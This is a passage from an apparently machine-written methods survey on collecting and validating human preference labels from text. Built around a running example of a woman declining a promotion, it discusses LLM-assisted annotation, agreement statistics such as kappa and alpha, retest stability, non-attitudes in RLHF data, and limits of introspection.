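This suits the fourth text about Dana very well. "She'd have said yes if the firm had a nursery" means that Dana would have preferred the promotion with a nursery to her present job, a choice she was never offered. The label "constraint" alone would leave out this preference, as well as leaving the two real jobs unranked. The second inference is riskier for written judgements, because an author may mention childcare first when it is only the most respectable of several reasons.

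### Labels for single steps

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues let a language model decide which parts of the behaviour a comment refers to. Their method repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts on its current estimate of the reward.
2. A person watches and writes a comment.
3. The program puts the comment into a prompt, together with the path the agent took and the positions of landmarks.
4. The language model first classifies the comment as an evaluation or a correction, then lists particular states (situations the agent could be in) and labels each as good or bad.
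5. The program updates the reward model with these labels, and the agent plans again.

The experiment had 26 participants, mostly university students, and used a grid of 5 by 10 squares. The agent took ten steps, each to the right or upwards, and was supposed to follow a grey path that only the participants could see. Pictures of household objects served as landmarks, so "go above the clock" became a good label for one square. Each square started with an estimated 50 per cent chance of lying on the path. The update rule raises that chance to 75 per cent after one good label or lowers it to 25 per cent after one bad label. Each run allowed four rounds of feedback, which GPT-4o translated into labels.

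| Feedback | Runs | Runs ending in a perfect path |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, with advice on how to write them | 51 | 25.5% |
| Comments, without advice | 45 | 0% |
| Choice between two paths | 56 | 0% |
| Sentiment of a comment | 41 | 0% |
| True reward for each square visited (simulated) | 50 | 25.0% |
| True total for the whole path (simulated) | 50 | 0% |

Comments worked better than choices between two paths only when people were given advice on how to write them. Without it, people wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which is useless to a coder that can see neither the path nor the star. The advice, a couple of short paragraphs, asked people to refer to step numbers or furniture and not to compare the path with earlier attempts. With it, the number of wrong steps fell by 42 per cent after one comment and to about a third of the original after four. In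 the first round, comments even worked better than the true reward, because a person can point to a good square that the agent has never visited.

Even with the advice, only 70.6 per cent of the labels were correct, compared with 63.7 per cent of labels derived from choices between paths. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also gave the same comments to five language models. Labels that all five models produced were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for labels that only one produced. Keeping only the labels that most models agree on would remove many errors. The choice of model also affected the final result. GPT-3.5 Turbo led to perfect paths in 9.8 per cent of runs, and Perplexity's sonar-reasoning, the best model they tried, did so in 31.4 per cent.

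A project that commissions texts can copy the advice by asking writers to say what would have changed Dana's mind, and to avoid remarks such as "just like last time" unless they explain what happened last time. A project that collects existing texts can't do this, so the results without advice are a better guide for it. The experiment was also easier than Dana's case in one important respect, because the grey path gave every comment a right answer that its writer could see.

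### Reasons from 100,000 dilemmas

For decisions more like Dana's, the largest attempt at extraction comes from psychology. In *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) drew mainly on r/Advice, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with decisions. They kept posts of 500 to 2,500 characters and had GPT-3.5 Turbo pick out those with exactly two options. The model then wrote three benefits and three drawbacks for each option. Other software converted each sentence into numbers representing its meaning, then measured its similarity to sentences describing 207 attributes from earlier research, such as safety, money or a sense of belonging. This produced over 1.2 million benefits and drawbacks from more than 100,000 dilemmas.

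This codebook had no "not stated" code. If Dana's post had given her evenings as the only reason she was torn about the promotion, the model would still have had to produce twelve sentences about the two jobs. To check the output, Bhatia and colleagues showed 49 people the posts and extracted sentences for 100 dilemmas. About two or three people judged each sentence, and ties did not count. By majority judgement, 95.5 per cent of the descriptions of the options were accurate, as were 90.3 per cent of the costs and benefits. Accuracy was highest for the first reason in each set and slightly lower for the second and third, as one would expect if the model was sometimes padding, but it stayed above 85 per cent. Nobody measured how many reasons in the posts the model had missed.

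A separate check of the 207 attributes gave 98.5 per cent accuracy, but the check was easy. People saw two reasons, one from the 20 that the software rated closest to an attribute and one from the 20 it rated farthest, and said which fitted the attribute better. Most reasons in real texts fall between these extremes.

Bhatia and colleagues then tested whether the attributes could predict choices. They asked 300 people to imagine being in each of eight dilemmas, all of which set family closeness against financial prudence, and to rate the two options. A simple model that weighted the attributes separately for each person accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in that person's ratings. Randomly generated attributes accounted for 14 per cent, because almost any set of numbers will partly fit only eight ratings per person. The gain from the real attributes was therefore about ten percentage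 points, and a second study with different dilemmas found nearly the same gain. In a harder test, the researchers predicted people's ratings of one dilemma from their ratings of others with similar attributes. This accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in the first study and 17 per cent in the second, while age and gender accounted for less than 2 per cent.

Two further studies help show how much information is lost when a machine does the coding. In each, about 300 people listed their thoughts while deciding on one dilemma, then marked every thought as a benefit or drawback of either option. These marks accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in ratings in one study and 32 per cent in the other. When a language model marked the same thoughts, the figures fell to 34 and 17 per cent. The ratings were also the same, so the loss comes from the change of coder.

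The people in the experiments were imagining somebody else's dilemma, so the results don't show what the original posters chose or whether they were glad of it afterwards. Bhatia and colleagues add that writers can't report influences they are unaware of. Another limit for preference learning is that the texts alone would not have shown how much each consideration matters. Extraction shows that Dana's decision involves family and money, but the weights on them came from people's ratings.

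### Correcting the count of labels

A coder who makes mistakes gives a wrong picture of the whole collection as well as of single texts. The picture of the whole is often easy to repair. Imagine a coder that finds 90 per cent of the texts that truly describe a preference and correctly rejects 80 per cent of the others, and suppose it labels 55 per cent of the collection "preference". Write q for that observed share, p for the true share, a for the first rate and b for the second. The coder's "preference" labels come from the true cases it finds and the others it wrongly lets in, so

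q = a·p + (1 − b)·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1) = (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 50%

In a collection of 1,000 texts, the coder finds 450 of the 500 true preferences and wrongly counts 100 of the other 500 texts as preferences, for a total of 550. The formula corrects the total to 500, but it doesn't identify the 100 wrong labels, and a preference model trained on these texts would learn from all 100.

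The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the two rates are estimated. If the project estimated them from a hand-coded sample with 50 texts of each kind, chance alone gives the corrected 50 per cent a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The correction is much less reliable when the coder is weak. With rates of 60 and 50 per cent, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point change in the observed share moves the corrected share by ten points. If the coder does no better than guessing, the denominator is zero. If the coder in the example labelled only 15 per cent of a new collection "preference", the formula would give minus 7 per cent. This impossible result is a sign that the old rates no longer hold.

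The coder's accuracy rates can change when the texts change. The 80 per cent is the average rate at which it rejects texts that don't describe a preference. If it tends to mistake constraints for preferences, a new batch full of childcare problems will lower that rate. The rates can also differ between groups within one collection. Suppose half the texts come from friends and half from relatives, and in each group 50 per cent truly describe a preference. The coder finds 90 per cent of these among friends but only 70 per cent among relatives, who write less directly, and it rejects 80 per cent of the other texts in both groups. It will label 55 per cent of friends' texts and 45 per cent of relatives' texts "preference". A project that corrects both with the average rates, 80 and 80, gets 58 per cent for friends and 42 per cent for relatives. The overall average of 50 per cent is correct, but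 the gap of about 17 points is false because the true share is the same in both groups. Estimating the rates separately for each group fixes this but takes more hand coding.

### How the choice of model changes the conclusion

Uneven errors like these appear to be common. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusions drawn from machine and human labels.

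The larger models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time and the smallest about 50 per cent. A wrong conclusion means finding a difference that the human labels did not support, missing one that they did, or getting its direction backwards. GPT-4o reversed the direction of 4 per cent of the real differences. On one task, labels that scored 93 per cent for agreement with the human labels still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The error rate did not depend on how well human coders agreed with one another.

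By deliberately picking among the models and prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where no difference existed. Where there was a real difference, they could produce a significant one in the wrong direction for 68 per cent of the hypotheses. They call the problem "LLM hacking" and stress that it also happens by accident, to researchers who pick one reasonable model and one reasonable prompt.

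These figures need some discounting. The study counts a result as wrong if it crosses the usual threshold of significance, even when the estimate has barely moved, and the error rate was close to 70 per cent for results near that threshold. Its models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones probably make fewer mistakes, although going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in one model family lowered the error rate by only five points. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, and a collection about people like Dana would contain many such texts.

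Projects can reduce the danger by committing to the models and prompts before looking at any results, then reporting all the results. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes running several prompts with the same meaning, measuring how often their labels match, and keeping the majority label. This reduces the effect of incidental wording, but it doesn't correct a codebook fault that affects every version of the prompt, such as the missing category for childcare.

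### Using the hand-coded subset to correct the rest

The random subset that people coded can be used to correct machine predictions as well as to estimate the two error rates. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which starts with a machine-based prediction for every text and uses the human labels to correct for errors. Suppose each text had a one in ten chance of hand coding. An unchecked text keeps its prediction, say a 0.7 chance of "preference". For a checked text, the method subtracts the prediction from the human label, multiplies the result by ten and adds it to the prediction. If the prediction was 0.7 and the human coder found no preference, the corrected value is 0.7 + 10 × (0 − 0.7) = −6.3. This value makes no sense as a label for one text, but it is useful in an average over the collection because the multiplied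 error also accounts for about nine similar texts that nobody checked.

The method works with any pattern of machine error, including different error rates for friends and relatives, as long as the researchers know each text's chance of selection and the human labels are correct. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels gave false positives 30 to 38 per cent of the time. Corrections like this one reduced that rate sharply but increased the rate of missed real differences by as much as 60 percentage points. Using 100 hand-coded texts and no machine labels kept false positives to around 10 per cent. Researchers who want to know whether relatives report more mistakes than friends may therefore do best to code a few hundred texts by hand and save the machine labels for training, which needs thousands.

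*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes the requirement that human labels be correct by adding another layer of labelling. A machine labels every text, two human coders label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates some of that sample. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. The main simulations use 50,000 texts. The coders label about 5,000 of them and, in two of the three scenarios, the expert adjudicates about 1,250 of those. In simulations and in a test on real Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the coders' labels carried some information.

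The expert can concentrate on texts where the coders disagree, but texts where they agree must also have some chance of selection. Two coders using the hurried codebook would agree that the childcare text shows a preference, and an expert who saw only disagreements would never see it. Chew and Williams claim only that the method recovers the label the expert would have given to every text. An expert who reads that Dana was afraid and will regret it can confirm that the author describes a mistake, but cannot tell from the text whether the author was right about her.

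## Measuring whether the judgements agree and repeat

A project can check whether the label is reliable across coders, authors and occasions before asking whether an author was right about Dana, which is harder to check. Each kind of reliability needs its own test, and a single "agreement" figure usually measures only reliability across coders.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
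|---|---|---|---|
| Between coders | The text | The coder | Two people label "She couldn't face it" |
| Between authors | The subject and the question | The author | Dana's sister and her manager each explain the refusal |
| Over time | The author, subject and question | The date | Her sister answers again a month later |

A good result on one reliability test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single scholar labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, the scholar gave them the same labels at least 99 per cent of the time. The paper points out that a second scholar might still have labelled them differently, and that stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

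### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders separately label 100 texts as "preference" or "other". Both choose "preference" for 70 texts and "other" for 10, and they disagree about the remaining 20, ten in each direction. They agree on 80 per cent of the texts, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each coder used "preference" 80 times. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 68 per cent of the texts on average, with both choosing "preference" for 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) and "other" for 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2).

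Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance. Then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and coders who disagree more often than chance get a negative score.

Kappa depends on the mix of texts as well as on the coders. If the coders had agreed that 40 texts were preferences and 40 were not, and had again split evenly on the other 20, they would have disagreed just as often, but chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.60. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to lopsided labels. For the original 100 texts, AC1 is 0.71.

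Reporting the 0.71 without the 0.375 would hide how often the coders disagreed about "other". At least one coder chose it for 30 of the texts, and both chose it for only ten. If the mistakes and constraints fall under "other", the coders are unreliable on exactly the labels that behaviour can't supply. The sample is also small. With 100 texts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.375 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, which is why James recommends reporting an interval.

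Cohen's kappa needs two coders who have both labelled every text. Fleiss' kappa allows more coders, but every text must have the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is the measure to use when five coders share out a collection and each reads only part of it, or when they rate how strongly Dana wanted the promotion on a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

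α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha is 0.378 for the 100 texts. With two coders and no missing labels, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although James calls them mathematically equivalent. They differ because alpha estimates chance agreement from the coders' pooled labels, while kappa uses each coder's own label proportions.

Because alpha allows missing answers, it can miss disagreements that involve the "not stated" code. The code means missing data in training, but a project must count it as an answer when measuring agreement. If one coder reads a preference into the text about childcare and the other correctly answers "not stated", a program that treats the second answer as missing will drop the text from the calculation.

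### When a low kappa does little harm

A recent legal project got almost the same kappa as the invented coders. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used four language models to label 2,400 AI-written answers to questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. The models first recorded whether each answer attempted the question or declined for lack of evidence, then labelled the 1,139 attempts for faithfulness (whether the legal passages supplied with the question supported the answer), correctness and completeness.

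The models agreed on faithfulness 84.3 per cent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.379. Kappa was low because the labels were again unevenly distributed. With 86 per cent of them "fully supported", the models would have agreed 74.7 per cent of the time by chance. Even so, the training data barely changed when the researchers rebuilt it from the independent labels. Of 1,220 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, 91.7 per cent kept the same answer as the better one and 1.2 per cent reversed.

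Both results can hold because few comparisons depended on faithfulness. The first criterion for choosing the better answer is whether each answer attempted the question. Faithfulness, then correctness, then completeness count only if the answers are still tied and the supplied passages contain the evidence. The first criterion settled 957 comparisons, while faithfulness settled only 169. The models agreed almost perfectly on whether answers attempted the question, with a kappa of 0.998.

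The overall survival rate of 91.7 per cent therefore makes some of the labels look more reliable than they are. Franzone and colleagues report that 99.8 per cent of the comparisons settled by attempting or declining survived, which is about 955. That leaves about 164 survivors among the 263 comparisons settled by the other three labels, or 62 per cent. Most of the rest must have become ties, since only 15 comparisons in the whole set reversed. A preference model would have very reliable data for learning when to decline, but much weaker data for learning about faithfulness.

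A project on career decisions could run the same check by rebuilding its training comparisons from a second coder's labels and counting how many still hold. It should count separately for comparisons that depend on a preference, a mistake or a constraint, because if most comparisons are easy to label, a high overall count could hide problems in the rest.

### Thresholds and the objections to them

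Many papers describe their kappa using the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Krippendorff is stricter about alpha, advising researchers to rely on data at 0.80 or above and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. For the intraclass correlation, a related measure for numerical ratings, medical researchers often want more than 0.75.

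These limits are conventions, and James collects several objections to them. Wong and colleagues consider fixed limits too rigid for subjective tasks and prefer to compare a project's agreement with the agreement reached when the same task is repeated. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 language datasets and found that many papers reported kappa without accounting for lopsided labels, sample size or the annotators' expertise. The legal comparisons add another objection, since disagreement about faithfulness would have done far more damage at the same kappa if faithfulness had decided most of the pairs.

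The result can also depend on which version of a formula the researchers use. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people judge whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Pairs of judges agreed 83.3 per cent of the time. The paper reports a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797, just below Krippendorff's upper limit. With only two possible verdicts, the plain formula can't give more than about 0.67 at that rate of agreement. For this project's mix of successes and failures, it gives about 0.66, just below Krippendorff's lower limit.

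Agreement can also vary with when annotators work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes annotators who labelled the sentiment of tweets in their own time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that they all labelled within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. The longest delays came in the later batches, so the delay itself may not be the cause. Still, a project that finds a kappa of 0.98 on a matter of judgement should check that its annotators worked separately.

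A sensible threshold for the pilot would name the formula, apply to each label separately and come with a confidence interval.

### How many authors to ask

Better instructions can often help two coders agree. They help much less when raters know different things about the person they are judging, as Dana's sister and her manager do. In that case, the usual remedy is to collect more judgements and average them.

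Imagine that authors read about many people's career decisions and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each decision is to have been a mistake. Suppose 30 per cent of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the cases, and 70 per cent comes from the individual authors, who vary in severity, mood and attention. The reliability of a single author, r, is then 0.30. Averaging over k authors keeps the variation between cases and divides the authors' part by k, so the reliability of the average is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/k). The general version is the Spearman-Brown formula:

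r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The repeatability of the combined judgement is 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68 with five authors, 0.81 with ten and 0.90 with twenty. Adding authors doesn't make them agree with one another any better. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, likewise notes that adding annotators tends to make the combined label more repeatable, but that agreement between individuals doesn't depend on how many there are. Its makers measured repeatability by splitting the annotators into random halves a thousand times and counting how often both halves gave a text the same label.

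The formula assumes that authors err independently, so it doesn't suit forum users who have read earlier replies or colleagues who have discussed Dana with each other. Finding enough informed authors is also a problem. A project can recruit twenty strangers in an afternoon, but perhaps only four or five people know why Dana refused.

A high r_k also does not rule out a bias that all the authors share. Suppose that two thirds of the 0.30 variation between cases (0.20) reflects real differences in whether people made mistakes, and the other third (0.10) comes from a shared prejudice, such as treating any refusal of a large pay rise as foolish. Averaging twenty authors shrinks the individual part from 0.70 to 0.035 but leaves the prejudice at 0.10. About 60 per cent of the variation in the average then reflects real differences, 30 per cent comes from prejudice and 10 per cent is individual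 variation. The reliability of the average is still 0.90, because the formula counts the prejudice as a difference between cases. Without the prejudice, the average would be more accurate even though its reliability would be lower.

### Asking the same person again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) has some of the best figures on whether people repeat their moral judgements. Participants read about two imaginary patients at a time and chose who should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of the two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details rearranged to make the pairs harder to recognise.

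People gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three easy pairs, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs. One controversial pair divided the group almost evenly, with 53 per cent of answers favouring one patient. If everyone had answered that pair by tossing a coin, each person's more common answer would have made up only about 60 per cent of their answers, but the actual figure was 86 per cent. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who held different views fairly steadily.

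A project that asks each person the same question only twice will probably get results that look worse, because either answer may be the unusual one. Judging from the average and spread for that pair, about one person in five would give different answers on any two occasions.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages conflicted. They had all passed the attention checks, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the variation. Some people came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on, while others fluctuated without any clear pattern. Models trained on participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for people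 whose answers were unstable.

Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI should follow when someone changes her mind. The later answer seems better if she reflected in between, but there is no reason to favour either if she was just tired. We can sometimes tell these cases apart if she wrote down her reasons, but not from her choices alone. None of the kidney studies asked people to write about what somebody else wanted, so texts about Dana might be more or less stable than the answers in those studies.

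Repeating a written judgement needs more care than repeating a choice. In March Dana's sister might write about evenings at home, and in April about childcare, because she has a different conversation in mind, even though her view hasn't changed. She should therefore answer the same fixed question both times and say whether she has learned anything new. If Dana told her in the meantime that she regrets refusing, a different answer would reflect that news, so it wouldn't show that the sister is unreliable. One coder should label both texts without knowing that they belong together. The coder should also relabel some unchanged texts, to separate the sister's inconsistency from the coder's.

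Retests cost money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's warning that the extra work can also make people careless, distracted or too tired to keep up their standards. Repeating only a small random subset limits the extra work.

### Opinions that begin with the question

Some people change their answer because they never had an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies sixty years of survey research to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. It starts with Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people answered more or less at random when asked the same political question at different times. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People with no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey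 offers "I don't know" as an option.

A constructed preference is one that a person builds from whatever comes to mind, because she cares about the matter but has no ready-made view. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this account in 1995, drawing on results such as people choosing A over B and then giving B the higher score. People also choose differently when told that 90 per cent of patients survive than when told that 10 per cent die.

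One argument for training on constructed preferences is that the Bradley-Terry formula gives a fair description of a weak preference. If someone picks A in three contexts out of four, the formula gives A a lead of about 1.1 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument but object that the formula also gives a score to a non-attitude, where no preference exists, and to an answer that changed only because the wording changed.

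Commissioned judgements about Dana could easily include both kinds. A colleague who has never wondered whether Dana will regret refusing will probably still answer if a researcher asks. Someone who writes about Dana on a forum without being asked at least had something to say, even if they worked it out while typing.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks, which would look like this for Dana:

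| Check | How to run it | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ask the same question a month later | No opinion |
| Wording | Ask whether refusing was a mistake for her, or whether it was the right choice for her | An opinion built from the wording |
| Order | List "preference" before "mistake", then the other way round | Low effort |
| Related questions | Ask what she wanted, and what she would do if the offer came again | No settled view of her |

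Authors can pass all four checks and still interpret the question differently. For example, one may consistently take "mistake" to mean something that damages Dana's career, while another may consistently take it to mean something she will regret. Interviews or statistical comparisons of how different groups answer related questions can uncover this.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. They found 44 cases where one person scored the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person, for example, scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled preference.

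The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' own view of the content. They counted swings in the ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to have an opinion about one.

The PluriHarms dataset contains ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Where two requests meant the same thing, 16.7 per cent of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests.

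Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes the average score more lenient. They may be right, but the scale itself could produce some of the effect, since someone who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better preference model. They also found no background trait that predicted much of the inconsistency, so a project can't simply screen for consistent raters when it recruits.

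### When an AI supplies the argument

If people form their judgements partly while answering, an argument they read at that moment can affect the judgement they give. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this on common-sense questions, for which people need little expert help. They took 100 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer each, and had GPT-4o write one short argument for each answer and one against it. People then saw an answer with the argument for it, the argument against it or both, and rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each combination, giving 3,000 ratings.

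The arguments described circumstances that might hold but added no facts about the situation. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the argument against "bedroom" was that people in many households share one. Arguments against an answer lowered its average rating by 0.94 points on one set of questions and 0.76 on the other. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of incorrect answers by almost half a point, but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suspect that defending something obvious makes people doubt it. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study, so the experiment compares different groups of people rather than tracking whether individuals changed their minds.

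In a project on career decisions, authors might ask a chatbot about Dana's case before they write their judgements, or coders might see a model's explanation before they choose a label. Either could raise agreement by giving everyone the same bias, so coders should record their own label before they see any machine-written reasoning.

### Reading a disagreement and settling it

Carelessness, ambiguity and real differences of opinion can all produce the same kappa, but they call for different remedies.

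Careless people fail questions with an obvious answer and contradict themselves when they see a question again. The kidney studies included patients who would lose years of life from a transplant, and anyone who gave one of them the kidney was presumably not reading the question carefully. The remedy is to discard the careless session or replace the coder.

When a text or the codebook is ambiguous, even attentive coders repeatedly disagree about the same few texts, such as "She couldn't face it", though they agree about most others. The project team can then write a rule, ask the author or use the "unclear" code.

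When people really differ, each person repeats their own answer but still disagrees with the others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes people who rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point, though two random ratings would be that close about half the time. Alpha between the raters was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters may have held different opinions or understood "similar in meaning" differently, and we can't tell which from repeat ratings alone.

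In OSReward, every annotator had to explain each verdict in writing. The three annotators agreed unanimously on 75 per cent of 1,128 recordings. For the other 282, two senior reviewers examined each recording together and settled the verdict by discussion rather than by vote. Sun and colleagues say that the written reasoning discouraged snap judgements and gave the reviewers something concrete to work with. The reviewers discarded 109 recordings with remaining quality problems instead of forcing a verdict, and a further check of the hard cases found 18 wrong labels. The labelling and reviews took about 800 hours.

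The method works well for disagreements between coders, because a reviewer can reread the text to see which words each coder relied on. It is harder to apply to authors, because someone reviewing judgements about Dana can't watch her decide the way the OSReward reviewers could watch what the agent had done. Discarding disputed cases would also leave the project with the people whose wishes are easiest to read.

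Suppose two colleagues write that Dana was afraid, and her sister writes that childcare was the problem. A majority vote would choose fear. Their written reasons might show that the colleagues were guessing from Dana's manner in a meeting, while the sister had helped her phone nurseries. A reviewer who knew this would give the sister's account more weight. But *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) scores annotators on their agreement with themselves and with one another, so its method would give the sister a lower score for disagreeing with the majority.

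Reasons can also mislead a reviewer, since a fluent author may sound better informed than she is. So before reading the arguments, the reviewer should check the record of how each author knew about the decision. If that doesn't settle the matter, the project should keep both labels until somebody can ask Dana.

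## Checking that the labels are true of the person

Coders and authors can agree perfectly about Dana and all be wrong. Ideally, a project would check a label's validity against a gold standard, a measurement that everyone already trusts. A clinic can check a quick test for an infection against a slower, better laboratory test, but no such test exists for what Dana wants. The project can look at what she says, what she does in other situations and how well somebody can predict her. All of these are evidence about her behaviour, and behaviour can't identify a preference without further assumptions.

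Economists meet the same difficulty when they try to value parts of life such as health or free time. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither what people say nor what they do always shows what they value. People may say that relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job. Dangerous jobs pay more, but they differ from safe jobs in other ways too, so the extra pay doesn't show how much people mind the danger. Someone who thinks life is priceless may still forget to fasten a seat belt. So a label that conflicts with what Dana did could still be right.

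According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference tends to stay the same when the person is retested or the question is reworded, to predict what she does, and to fit her related attitudes. These signs are useful but don't prove that a preference is genuine. A lifelong fear of failure would also be stable, predict many refusals and fit Dana's other attitudes.

### What people know about their own reasons

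Even if Dana agrees with her sister that childcare is to blame, the label "constraint" may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses, and may not realise that something they noticed has influenced them. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment (recounted in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu, 2026), people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people described differences between the stockings that did not exist.

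Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves by judging which causes are plausible, much as an onlooker would. If so, Dana and her sister might both blame childcare because everybody knows it keeps parents out of demanding jobs. Their agreement would then add little to what either wrote alone.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this, arguing that the review was selective and that its data don't hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the cues that tell people what an experimenter expects. It also objects to treating similar explanations from subjects and observers as evidence that subjects lack access to their own minds, since both groups might be right. Other critics reanalysed one of the experiments and found signs that people did know something about their reasons. They suggested studying when people have such knowledge instead of whether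 they have it at all.

Dana probably knows whether she rang any nurseries and what they charged. She is less likely to know how much her manager's tone put her off. Her memory also fades. In experiments that asked people to recall their thoughts after a task, people forgot and invented a good deal. A project should ask her soon afterwards, and ask about events and feelings as well as causes.

People can also be wrong about their own general preferences. *How do people translate their experiences into abstract attribute preferences?* (Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood, 2019) compares the qualities people say they want in a partner with the qualities that raise their opinion of particular people. The two correlate at about 0.20 when people judge photographs or written descriptions, and at less than 0.05 when they meet face to face.

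Their own experiments suggest one reason. Participants won or lost points on dates with 24 imaginary people, who had different amounts of an invented trait called "Melb". When Melb was the only trait, participants judged fairly well how much it had helped them. Adding a second trait made their judgements worse. Participants also said they valued Melb more when their dates had a lot of it on average, even if it had no more effect on their points. Dana might similarly overstate how much she values short hours because all her jobs have had them. Asking about two particular jobs avoids some of this problem.

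### Defending a choice they did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people will explain choices they never made, an effect called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In 3 of the 15 rounds, they used a card trick to swap in the rejected face. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87 per cent of the swaps went undetected at the time and 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had. For moral attitudes, Wu reports that people detect between a third and a half of the changes at the time.

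A coder with only the text would struggle to spot the false explanations. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that earlier comparisons found no significant difference in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones.

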